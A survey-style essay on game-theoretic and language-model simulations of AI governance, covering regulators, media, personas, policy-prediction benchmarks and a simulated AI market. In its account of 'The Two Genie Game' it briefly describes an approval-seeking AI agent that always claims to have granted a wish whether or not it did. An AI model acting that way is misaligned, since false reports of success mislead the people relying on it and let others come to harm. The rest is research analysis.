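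The effect of reporting depends on whom the commentators investigate. When they expose developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing and a safe one earns 3.5. Developers then become safe without enforcement, so regulators have no reason to pay for it, and reporting replaces the regulator. When commentators expose regulators instead, a lax regulator loses its funding, as it does when users check its record themselves. Reporting then supports the regulator, provided that enforcement is affordable.

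Replacing the regulator with commentators is fragile, although it looks cheaper. If commentators go back to guessing, users adopt half of all products, whether or not they are safe. A safe developer then earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 2. An enforcing regulator would reduce the unsafe developer's payoff to 1.25, less than the safe developer's. But with the standard payoffs, that regulator would earn 0.25 less than a lax one, so enforcement would not return when it was needed.

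Reporting on regulators tolerates more mistakes. If developers are safe and the enforcement cost is 0.5, reporting based on guesses is still worthwhile as long as the guesses are wrong less than about 44% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At an enforcement cost of 2, they would have to be wrong less than 25% of the time.

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play this game, as *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* did with the version without commentators.

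The model's treatment of commentators' reputation is probably its weakest part. Commentators gain by correctly warning users about an unsafe product, even though users who heed the warning never find out whether it was right. Sensational or biased reporting brings no extra reward, which seems inconsistent with how parts of the press make money.

### When users pay for the news

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator and let users choose their news source. A good outlet charges a fee and, in the main runs, judges developers correctly 90% of the time. A bad outlet is free and makes random recommendations. Users can also adopt everything or nothing.

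In one set of runs, a safe product is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and the fee for news is 0.05. Users then do better by paying for news than by adopting blindly only while more than about 12% of developers are unsafe. A developer gains 0.4 from adoption and spends 0.2 on safety, so if all users either read the good outlet or adopt blindly, safety is the more profitable choice only while more than about 62% of them are readers. This produces another cycle, in which good reporting leads developers to make safe products, users stop paying for news, developers stop investing in safety, and users start paying again.

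Sometimes they do not return. In these runs, the cycle continued if half of the developers started out safe, but if only 45% did, it collapsed, leaving only unsafe developers and users who refused everything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points with a somewhat higher fee and a lower cost of safety, and 38.6% ended in collapse.

These results come from equations that assume an infinite population in which nobody experiments. When the researchers simulated 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally switched strategy at random, the population repeatedly recovered from collapse. Whether a loss of public trust is permanent in this model therefore depends on whether a few people keep trying new products, which the payoffs don't determine.

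The paper's examples suggest that the press also influences companies in ways the model leaves out. In 2024 Google improved its AI search summaries after one advised putting glue on pizza. This fits the model fairly well, since users learned something about the product from the story. The same year, the news site Vox revealed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI dropped them. Those clauses had little to do with whether ChatGPT was safe to use, so the pressure probably came more from employees and public opinion than from customers comparing products.

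### What users know, suffer and can refuse

The models differ most in what users can see. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, the regulator's record is public, free and accurate. They acknowledge that this would take work in practice, including a register linking each evaluation to its AI system. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users pay for information, but a check always gives the right answer. Assuming perfect checks is generous for advanced AI, because users who can notice a chatbot's wrong answer still cannot see which tests its developer skipped.

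A more serious limitation is that the harm in the model falls on the user. Suppose an unsafe image generator gives its user a benefit of 0.8 but does harm of 2 to other people, because it makes convincing fake pictures of them. A user who discovered this would have no selfish reason to stop, and a model that measured success by adoption would miss the harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that they leave out harm to society as a whole, such as biased decisions and political polarisation, and that including it would take a substantially different model.

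*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) does include some harm to others. Villagers choose between two AI agents, presented as genies. One seeks approval and always claims to have granted the wish, while the other weighs the harm and sometimes refuses. Part of the harm from a wish falls on other villagers, and villagers talk to each other about what happened. Under certain assumptions about how readily they listen, the careful agent takes over once enough villagers have adopted it, and it stays in place even if it judges harm differently from the community. However, harm to others affects a villager's choice only as far as that villager cares about it, and the victims can respond only by choosing an agent themselves.

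Many people also can't refuse to have AI used on them. An employer may use it to screen job applications, for example, and the applicant is not the customer. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, people who can't refuse would have the same effect as blind users, so if enforcement is cheap, one discerning user in eight would still be enough to protect them. That works only if the discerning users and the people who can't refuse depend on the same regulator. Software sold to welfare offices or prisons may have no discerning users among the people it affects.

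### Citizens who are not users

A citizen can be harmed by an AI system without using it, and can vote, protest, join a lawsuit or complain to a newspaper. The models include almost no citizens in this sense. The market simulation by Dave and colleagues represents people only as consumers, though it divides them into segments. No agent-based or evolutionary model of AI governance with voters or protesters seems to have been published, although one may have gone unnoticed. The closest is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise for people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that US elections in the exercise affect AI legislation, but that AI becomes the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end.

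Models of pollution control show how citizens could be added to models of AI governance. In *Evolutionary game analysis of environmental pollution control under the government regulation*, the public chooses whether to help supervise companies, which takes time and effort. Illegal emissions harm the public either way. A strict local government fines polluters whether or not the public takes part. If the government is lax, a polluter pays a fine and compensation only when the public takes part, and the government is penalised as well. Citizens can therefore punish both the company and the regulator, even if they aren't the company's customers. In an AI version, people shown in fake pictures could decide whether to complain to a regulator based on the compensation they expected and the effort of complaining.

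More evidence is available to test such a model on pollution than on AI. *The Relationship among Government, Enterprise, and Public in Environmental Governance* compares its game-theory model with ten years of data from 30 Chinese provinces.

A model would also need different rules for public pressure on AI than for a consumer's refusal to buy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) finds that deceptive uses of AI by political campaigns increase support for stricter regulation and even for a ban on AI development, while the parties responsible may suffer little or no political damage. If a model included this effect, one actor's misconduct would lead to penalties for careful developers too and weaken their reason to be careful, whereas in the user models the careless developer loses the sale.

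*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes public-interest groups, unions and employees who contest AI systems, sometimes before any harm has occurred. Some of them argue that certain uses are wrong no matter how well the technology works. The models don't represent this objection, because in them a safe product benefits everyone who adopts it.

Governments may also not respond to what citizens want. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and argues that policymakers are not really listening. Officials tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. A realistic model would need a rule for how much public pressure reaches the regulator, and the rule should allow for very little.

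Some researchers are trying to make it easier for citizens to be heard on AI policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), language models represent real people in policy discussions and are instructed never to attribute to those people a view they did not express.

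## Language models as simulated actors

A language model can play a developer, a regulator or a user in a simulation. The program describes the situation to the model in words and treats the reply as the actor's next move, so the modeller doesn't write a behaviour rule. Researchers have tried such actors in several of the games that evolutionary game theorists use to study AI policy, which makes it possible to see which conclusions change when a language model replaces the written rule.

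### From prompt to decision

Balabanova and colleagues published the prompt behind the language-model version of their media game. It is a form with blanks, which a program called FAIRGAME fills in before every decision. The finished prompt for a regulator contains:

- a short account of what regulators, developers, users and commentators each have to choose between;
- the actor's role and the names of the other three actors;
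- two choices, called Option A and Option B;
- the payoffs of all four actors for each of the 16 combinations of choices;
- an instruction to maximise its own rewards, a list of earlier choices, and an instruction to reply with the choice alone.

FAIRGAME sends a matching prompt for each of the other roles and calculates the payoffs from the four replies. No actor sees another's reply before choosing. In a game with several rounds, an actor's only memory is the list of earlier choices. The modeller can also add a persona, the part of the prompt that describes the actor's identity and goals.

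In the published example, Option A means enforcing the rules, at a cost of 5. The regulator earns between 2.8 and 5 more from Option B whatever the others do, so a best-response rule would pick B. A language model can reach the same answer by comparing eight pairs of numbers.

The prompt's wording could lead a model to a different choice. The opening account mentions the regulator's lenient course before the strict one, the developer's fast course before the careful one, and the user's refusal before adoption. The options are in the reverse order, with A standing for enforcement, safe work and adoption, and the prompt never explains what each option means. A model that chooses by the numbers would be unaffected, but one that matched the options to the account in order would get three of the four roles backwards. Balabanova and colleagues chose neutral labels so that words such as "trust"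 would not sway the models, and they left the effect of other wording to future research.

### What a language model adds and what it hides

A written rule covers only the situations its author foresaw, whereas a language-model actor can respond to a news story, a draft bill or a rival's argument, and can propose actions that nobody listed in advance. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, see this as an answer to the old complaint that actors in agent-based models follow rules too crude to represent real people.

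The drawback is that nobody can read the behaviour rule. Under the imitation rule, a modeller can lower β from 0.1 to 0.01 and see what happens when payoffs matter less. A language model has no such setting. Its rule lies in its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training, which *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls opaque and uninspectable. The modeller can reword the prompt or swap the model, but either may change many things at once. The same prompt can also produce different replies from run to run.

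Another problem is that language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so a pattern that seems to emerge from a simulation may be a known finding repeated from the training data. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* argues that its game avoids this problem because it is not a standard one. The game's payoffs may indeed be absent from the training data, but the data certainly include text about AI companies and their regulators.

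As Dave and colleagues point out, designers must therefore choose how much to leave to the language model and how much to fix in written rules. Some simulations mix the two.

### One policy, two models

In the evolutionary version of the trust game, letting users see the regulator's record leads to safe products and wide adoption as long as enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff only slightly. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* repeats the game with language-model actors. One user, one developer and one regulator play together, all running on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, and an unsafe product gives the user a payoff of −0.4 or 0.8.

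When the record was visible and the actors played a single round, the most common outcomes were roughly these:

| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Users adopt, developers are safe, regulators enforce | The same | Users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are lax |
| 5 | Users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are lax | Users tend to adopt, developers to be safe and regulators to enforce | The same as the evolutionary model |

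A government that relied on GPT-4o would conclude that publishing the regulator's record works even when enforcement is expensive, whereas one that relied on Mistral Large would conclude that publication destroys trust even when enforcement is cheap.

When the record is hidden, the evolutionary model predicts lax regulators and unsafe developers. Regulators played by GPT-4o often enforced, especially when the reward for catching unsafe developers was high. Some of its developers worked safely and others did not, and its users mostly refused the product. Payoffs alone cannot explain these refusals when an unsafe product is worth 0.8 and a safe one 4, because users gain from adopting either. Mistral Large behaved much like GPT-4o when the cost of enforcement was low, but when it was high, users adopted the product, developers worked safely and regulators enforced.

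The researchers suggest that the models combine the payoffs with training data about the real world, where many people only partly trust AI and companies differ in how careful they are. They also mention that language models can be poor at mathematics. The experiment does not separate these explanations. If the models draw on knowledge of real users, their departures from theory might be informative, but arithmetic errors would not help a policymaker.

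Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's play moved closer to the evolutionary prediction. Its simulated developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the game went on, while its simulated users showed little trust throughout. In Mistral Large's games, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

In the version with a visible record and cheap enforcement, the researchers also gave one actor at a time a personality, such as a user who avoids risk or a regulator who demands verification before release. Both models then mostly produced refusal, unsafe work and lax regulation. The researchers take the similarity between the models' results as a sign that specifying personalities makes results more repeatable. But these results are the opposite of the evolutionary prediction, which GPT-4o had matched before the researchers added personalities.

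Balabanova and colleagues ran one round of their media game with the same two models. Commentators investigated when they had enough reputation to gain, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o's commentators did so more often than Mistral Large's. When commentators reported on developers, regulators did not enforce, which also fits the theory.

The results differed in an important way when commentators reported on regulators. In the evolutionary model, such reporting gives regulators a reason to enforce, which is the main argument for it. The language-model regulators mostly stayed lax, though Mistral Large's enforced slightly more often. The case for having the press watch the regulator therefore does not hold when language models replace the evolutionary behaviour rule. Users adopted the product almost every time, which Balabanova and colleagues attribute to even an unsafe product being worth 0.8,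 though the same payoff had not persuaded GPT-4o's users in the trust game.

### Personas that outweigh payoffs

A persona can conflict with an actor's payoffs, though it seems a natural way to make the actor realistic. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested the effect of this conflict in a climate policy setting. An industrialist chooses whether to pollute or produce cleanly, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products.

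The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four actors to make the green choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for all four to make the opposite choice, which the researchers call a tragedy of the commons. In one of the 12, a trade embargo cuts off parts for clean technology and makes polluting seven times as profitable as usual.

Each scenario ran with and without personas, and with the payoffs either set out in a table or left for the actors to infer from the story. Manoranjan and Gaikwad repeated every version five times on four small models that anyone can download. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of weights. The table shows how often the four actors reached an equilibrium:

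| Model | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown, personas | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown, no personas | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden, no personas | Green scenarios, payoffs shown, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 0% | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0% | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

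With personas, the actors almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when given the full payoff table. Removing the personas raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B reached it by about 90 percentage points. The study's headline figure thus comes from one model, 12 scenarios and 60 runs per condition.

The fall is large partly because of how the study measures success. All four actors have to make the equilibrium choice, so one activist who campaigns regardless of the payoffs can reduce the rate to zero. Arguably that activist is behaving realistically and the payoff table is wrong, since real activists campaign partly because they value the cause. Requiring all four to agree also magnifies small changes. If the actors chose independently and were equally reliable, a fall from 96.1% to 16.6% would mean each one's chance of making the equilibrium choice had dropped from 99% to 64%.

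Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models follow payoffs once the personas are removed. But the results in the green scenarios fit me-first reasoning better, at least for the larger Qwen model. Its actors had no personas and could see that the payoffs favoured the green equilibrium, yet they missed it five times out of six. Actors without personas were also told to act strategically, which may have favoured choices that looked selfish, although this instruction did no such harm when the payoffs were hidden. The researchers also suggest that a table of 16 combinations may have been too much for the models to process.

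The wording of a persona also affected the outcomes. The researchers tried seven versions for each scenario without changing the payoffs, and got more than two different outcomes per scenario on average and as many as five in some.

These were small models playing a single round of a climate game, and larger models might handle the payoff table better. But the same danger exists in simulations of AI policy. A modeller who describes a simulated company as "a responsible AI developer" may get responsible behaviour under every policy tested and conclude that none of the policies is needed.

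### Checking whether a model can follow the race

A language model can return a perfectly valid choice without having understood the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* tests for this in the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with human players. The researchers put 685 questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the climate study:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
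| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but not keep track of the score. This matters because the argument for working safely in the race depends on expected payoff: the risk of losing everything at the end can outweigh the extra earnings from unsafe rounds.

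The researchers then gave the model a card with the immediate payoff, progress and risk of each choice already worked out. The share of unsafe moves rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the margins of error overlap. Average earnings hardly changed, so the card seems to have altered the model's play without improving it.

In another test, the researchers told the race as eight different stories and labelled the safe and unsafe choices P and Q, swapping the labels in some runs. When P meant safe, six of the stories changed how the model played compared with an abstract version, but none did when Q meant safe, even though the rules were identical. The model also failed the comprehension test, with only 12.5% of its updates to the state of the race correct, so its moves are weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety.

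The evolutionary model of this race predicts almost entirely unsafe play when the maximum risk of a setback is 10% or 60%, and almost none when it is 90%. When the race was presented as a story about technology, Qwen2.5-7B never played unsafely at any of the three levels, so its match with the prediction at 90% does not show that it was responding to the level of risk.

The main comprehension test covered only this small model from 2024. The result is a reason to test newer models before interpreting their play, but it does not show that they would fail.

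### Language models against human players

The same researchers also compared human play with that of seven newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used the first five rounds from 60 records of play for each model and 340 for people. People chose unsafe work 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

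GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%. But when the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, 52% of its records fitted none of the eleven groups, compared with 13% of all records. Relying on the average alone could have led a modeller to overestimate how well GPT-5.4-nano substitutes for people.

People's records fell into all eleven groups. All of Claude Opus 5's records and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two groups, both of which begin with the two players working safely, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three groups of mostly safe play. A simulated industry of copies of one such model would leave out most of the ways people play the race.

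Some of this uniformity may come from the set-up. Each model played against itself, so a model that always opens safely never had to respond to a rival that opened unsafely. The human players faced opponents who played in different ways. Pairing different models with one another would be a fairer test of how much their behaviour varies.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice also differed between models. For both people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's previous move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap in progress, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. A policy that works by making rivals' safety work visible might therefore affect simulated companies run on Claude Sonnet 5 much more than the same companies run on Gemini.

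A persona could reverse how a model responded to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano without a persona chose unsafe work 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a persona that welcomed risk, the figures were 63% when leading and 50% when last. Whether the simulation supports the idea that falling behind makes developers reckless therefore depends on a sentence about the company's executive.

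Five of the seven models are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. But the two Claude models are more capable and were among the least varied, so greater capability does not seem to make models as varied as people.

### Predicting who gains from a policy

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* uses real policies rather than games with invented payoffs, which have no correct answer to check against. Its dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. A language model is given a policy's title and summary and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm them.

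The main test of simulated actors covers 153 policies from 2024 onwards and 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers and leading AI labs. The researchers compared three methods. In the first, a language model judges the effect on every affected stakeholder in response to a single prompt. In the second, each stakeholder is a separate language-model actor that judges how the policy would affect it. In the third, the actors also read one another's answers and revise their own once.

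The score is called macro-F1. For each of the two answers, "benefit" and "harm", the researchers calculate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, precision is the share of the model's "harm" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real harms that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, so a model cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. In this test, a model that did so would be right 64% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.78 for the common answer and zero for the other, giving a macro-F1 of 0.39.

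| Model | One joint prompt | Separate actors | Separate actors after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The joint prompt outperformed the separate prompts by 0.07 to 0.12 with every model. The researchers think that seeing all the stakeholders together lets a model compare them, and that reading the others' answers afterwards is no substitute. But the joint prompt also asks for a neutral analyst's view, whereas the separate prompts ask each actor to reason only from its own interests. Some of the gap could come from the role-play. Testing separate prompts that ask for a neutral analyst's view of each stakeholder would show how much.

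More detailed personas did not reliably improve the results. When the researchers described what each stakeholder does, wants and fears, the score for DeepSeek-V3's separate actors fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on a slightly smaller set of policies. Adding 16 examples of earlier policies and their effects raised it to 0.72. Training on past cases helped even more in a related test with 12 broad categories of stakeholder, where a small model trained this way scored 0.85 and the best of the much larger models without this training scored 0.67.

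The main test uses old models, with the version of GPT-3.5 dating from June 2023 and the other two from 2024. This is partly deliberate, because a recent model's training data might include the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Even GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly end in September 2021, answered four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards with details suggesting that its data covered them. Newer models might narrow the gap between the methods, but a fair test would require policies adopted after their training ended.

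The answers treated as correct may also contain errors, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted them from the expert analyses, and the experts may have misjudged who would gain. A high score therefore means agreement with Claude's reading of those analyses.

A simple rule for predicting whether a bill would pass scored 0.86 out of 1 on 99 bills. The rule used only whether the bill was before the US Congress, where few AI bills pass. Language models that read the bill's text scored 0.80. They beat the rule, scoring 0.89, only when they also had a list of the events that led up to the bill.

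### Dialogue and persuasion

The clearest difference between language-model actors and written rules is that the actors can talk to each other. In PolicyCast, conversation did not consistently improve the predictions. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, private messages lowered Qwen2.5-72B's macro-F1 by 0.09, and letting every actor read all the current answers lowered it by 0.04. A debate between opponents did not change the score, mainly because the actors changed only 4% of their answers.

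The researchers also simulated the October 2022 US restrictions on chip exports, with 10 or 13 actors arguing for ten rounds. No actor changed its official position in any of the three runs. In one run, actors reported 13 times that their position had shifted, but in 12 of those cases they restated the position they already held.

The simulated actors did respond to proposals, though, and the researchers tested why. They took 121 cases in which an actor run on DeepSeek-V3 had accepted a partner's proposal, returned the actor to the moment before, and changed one part of the prompt. A different language model, which did not know which prompt the actor had received, then judged whether it took up the proposed action:

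| What the actor received | Took up the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
| The action named as an available option, with no argument | 40.5% |

The pitch raised adoption sixfold, to 35.5%, but naming the option without arguing for it raised adoption to 40.5%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the pitch may not have been worse than a bare mention, but the test detected no added benefit from its arguments. Without the bare-mention condition, the simulation would have appeared to show persuasion.

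This is a problem for anyone using such a simulation to find out which arguments would persuade a regulator. It also means modellers influence the result when they list the available actions. If a prompt mentions a voluntary pause, the simulated labs may become much more likely to choose one.

Changing the prompt could easily produce alliances between rival blocs. None of the 77 coalitions that formed in one run of the export-control simulation linked US and Chinese actors. When the prompt asked actors to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A plausible alliance could also differ from the real relationship. Simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other to supply computing power to researchers, but the real companies had made separate commitments to a government programme.

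### The dispute over validation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for using language models in place of human research subjects. Their best evidence comes from surveys and experiments. In a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Members of the public who made the same predictions predicted 84%. Another team interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The models predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

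Anthis and colleagues list five problems with the method: too little variety, errors about particular groups, a tendency to please, human-like answers that come from processes unlike human ones, and failure in unfamiliar situations. One of their examples is a game in which a player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while the median human choice was 17. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than raising a false one.

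They expect many of the problems to shrink as models improve, and the results from the 70 experiments partly support this. Two versions of GPT-3 did very badly, GPT-3.5 came close to the human forecasters, and GPT-4 beat them. The results on AI policy are less encouraging. In PolicyCast, the oldest of the three models best predicted who gains or loses, and the much newer models in the race still showed less variety than people do.

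Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models solve the long-standing main problem of agent-based modelling, which is showing that a simulation resembles the world. They reviewed 35 studies in which language-model actors interact. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that fifteen of these relied solely on subjective judgements of plausibility. In such a study, people or another language model might rate whether a conversation seems believable. This is a particularly weak test for language models because they are especially good at producing believable text, so a simulated regulator can write like a real one but enforce the rules far more often.

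The review also has limits, because one person classified all the studies and the March 2025 search missed the 2026 work on AI policy. But its recommendations are modest. A study should check the behaviour it is about, compare it with data from people, and report several runs, varying the main settings where possible. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a similar demand in its title.

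The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of simulation. The interview study is among the strongest evidence Anthis and colleagues have, and Larooij and Törnberg left it out of their review because its simulated people do not interact. A model that predicts one person's survey answers may still get a market or a negotiation wrong, because each actor's error changes the situation the next one faces.

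AI governance is hard to simulate with language models, even by the optimists' standards. Researchers can interview a thousand Americans and check a model's predictions against their survey answers, but they can't do the same with the few people who run leading AI companies. The human players in the AI race were online volunteers, so a language model that matched them perfectly might still predict company leaders' decisions poorly.

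Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking a language model to predict a person's behaviour as an expert would, instead of asking it to play the person. The joint prompt in PolicyCast is similar and did better than role-play. A government that wants to forecast who will object to a bill may get a cheaper and more accurate answer from a single well-designed question than from a simulated society.

Language models don't need to resemble people when researchers are studying decisions that AI systems will make. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* raises the possibility that companies and developers will use AI agents to help draft rules for AI. In that case, the disagreement between GPT-4o and Mistral Large would be a useful finding about the two models and a warning that the choice of model could change the rules. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the models and prompts that those companies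 use.

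## Simulations of a whole AI market

The games that researchers have had language models play involve at most four kinds of actor. A real AI company also has to satisfy investors, the organisations that test its systems, and customers who want different things. Dave and colleagues put all of these into one simulation. It has six developers, an evaluator that runs the benchmarks, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 consumer segments. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing one month.

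In the main runs, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 controls the developers, the funders and the regulator, and every other actor follows written rules. Dave and colleagues also built a version in which all the actors follow written rules. A run costs one or two dollars with the language model and about a thousandth of that without it, so they ran each set-up 10 times with the model and 50 times without it.

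### One month in the market

The simulation describes each developer's AI system with six numbers between 0 and 1, one each for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to carry out tasks with tools. The developers resemble real companies but have invented names, so that the language model cannot rely on its training data about OpenAI or Google.

Developers move first. Each sees last month's benchmark scores, rivals' announcements, the news, and its own market share, funding and incidents. It doesn't see rivals' budgets or how much weight each benchmark gives to each skill, so it guesses the weights from its own results. It then divides its budget between research, safety and product. A developer played by a language model asks to spend more, less or the same on each, and the program applies the average of its last three plans, because real companies take time to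 change course.

Research spending improves the system's skills, but quadrupling it only doubles the progress. Safety spending improves the safety skill and makes incidents less likely. Product spending helps the developer understand what its users want and makes those users slower to leave. Every developer directs 80% of its research toward what it thinks the benchmarks reward and 20% toward what it thinks users want, and neither the language model nor the written rules can change that split.

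The evaluator then tests every system and publishes each developer's best result so far, so published scores never fall. Developers compare the scores with what they expected and revise their guesses about the weights.

Incidents come next. A developer's chance of having one that month is roughly

20% × (1 − 1.5 × safety's share of its budget) × (0.3 + 1.5 × its market share) × √(size of the market),

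with a minimum of 2% and a maximum of 50%. The market starts at size 1 and grows by 3% a month. At the start, a developer that spends a fifth of its budget on safety and has a fifth of the market faces a chance of 8.4%. With three fifths of the market, it would face 16.8%. Recent serious incidents raise the chance, and an active sanction lowers it by a quarter. Half of all incidents are minor and 7% are critical. The formula ignores how safe the system has become, so a developer with a very safe system gains no protection from it once it cuts its safety budget.

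The news outlet reports every critical incident and has only six headlines for other events. Consumers then decide whether to switch developers by weighing published scores against their own experience. Scores get 85% of the weight among consumers who follow leaderboards most closely and 25% among cautious businesses.

The regulator sees scores, market shares, incidents and news, and can take these steps:

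| Step | Effect in the simulation | Wait before the rule-based regulator can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for voluntary commitments | Developers talk more about safety in public | 3 months |
| Publish an advisory | Businesses and cautious users trust leaderboards 10% less | 4 months |
| Require safety disclosure | Research becomes 5% less efficient | 6 months |
| Order an audit | Research becomes 15% less efficient for three months | 8 months |
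| Impose a sanction | Research becomes less efficient and funders give 10% less | 10 months |

The regulator can also open an emergency investigation after a critical incident. The rule-based regulator chooses a stronger response as the incident rate passes 5%, 15% and 25%. The language-model regulator may take any step in any order, as long as it waits three months after its last one. Audits are advisory and cannot stop a release. A language-model developer's prompt has no section on what the regulator has done, so the developer notices an audit mainly as slower progress, and the threat of a sanction can hardly deter it.

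Funders move last, and their money arrives the following month. Under the written rules, all four kinds of funder favour developers with few incidents and a large or growing market share.

In one run that Dave and colleagues describe, the market leader had a critical incident after 25 months and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month as customers left. The regulator didn't order an audit until five months later.

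### Scores, satisfaction and private test items

The main outcome is the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues subtract users' satisfaction from the published score, giving more weight to large user segments and to those whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. Satisfaction depends on a system's true skills. A positive gap means that the benchmark overstates how well systems serve users.

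Gaps arise because benchmarks and users weight skills differently. On average, the 13 benchmarks give reasoning a weight of 0.26, while users give it 0.18. For communication, the initial weights are 0.17 for benchmarks and 0.27 for users. Developers who chase scores therefore improve reasoning more, and communication less, than users would like.

Evaluators often keep test items private so that developers can't train on them. In the simulation, private items test a slightly different mix of skills from public ones, and their scores come out every three months. Suppose the public items of a medical benchmark test 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, while the private items test the two equally. A developer with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning scores 0.57 on the public items and 0.60 on the private ones. Its users get the same system either way. If their satisfaction is 0.55, switching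 to private items widens the gap between score and satisfaction from 0.02 to 0.05. If it is 0.65, both scores are too low, and the switch narrows the gap from 0.08 to 0.05.

When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap widened on three with the language model and on four with written rules. It shrank on the rest. The table gives the share of paired runs in which the gap widened. In the control runs, scores were still delayed, but private items tested the same mix of skills as public ones.

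| Benchmark | Private, language model | Private, written rules | Control, language model | Control, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Following | 100% | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| Clinical Reasoning | 100% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Legal Reasoning | 100% | 96% | 60% | 40% |
| Adversarial Robustness | 0% | 76% | 60% | 46% |
| Long Context | 0% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| The other eight | 0% | 0–8% | 40–70% | 42–56% |

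In the control runs, the gap widened about as often as it shrank, so the consistent pattern comes from the different mix of skills, not the delay. The changes are small. For benchmarks with partly private items, the different mix moved the gap by about 0.014, while scores end up around 0.7.

### How much the set-up decides

Most of this result is arithmetic. Satisfaction doesn't depend on the test, so the change in the gap is the sum, over the six skills, of each skill times the change in its weight. In the rule-based version, rescoring the same systems accounts for 93 to 96% of the change, and developers' reactions to private testing account for very little. The 40 months still matter, because the same sum gives the wrong direction on three of the 13 benchmarks if it uses the skills developers start with, which months of chasing scores have not yet made uneven.

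Which benchmarks widen also depends on Dave and colleagues' choices, including the private mix of skills, which they wrote by hand. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge at the start, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, although Instruction Following still did. If only the consumers who care most about safety count, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between widening and not widening.

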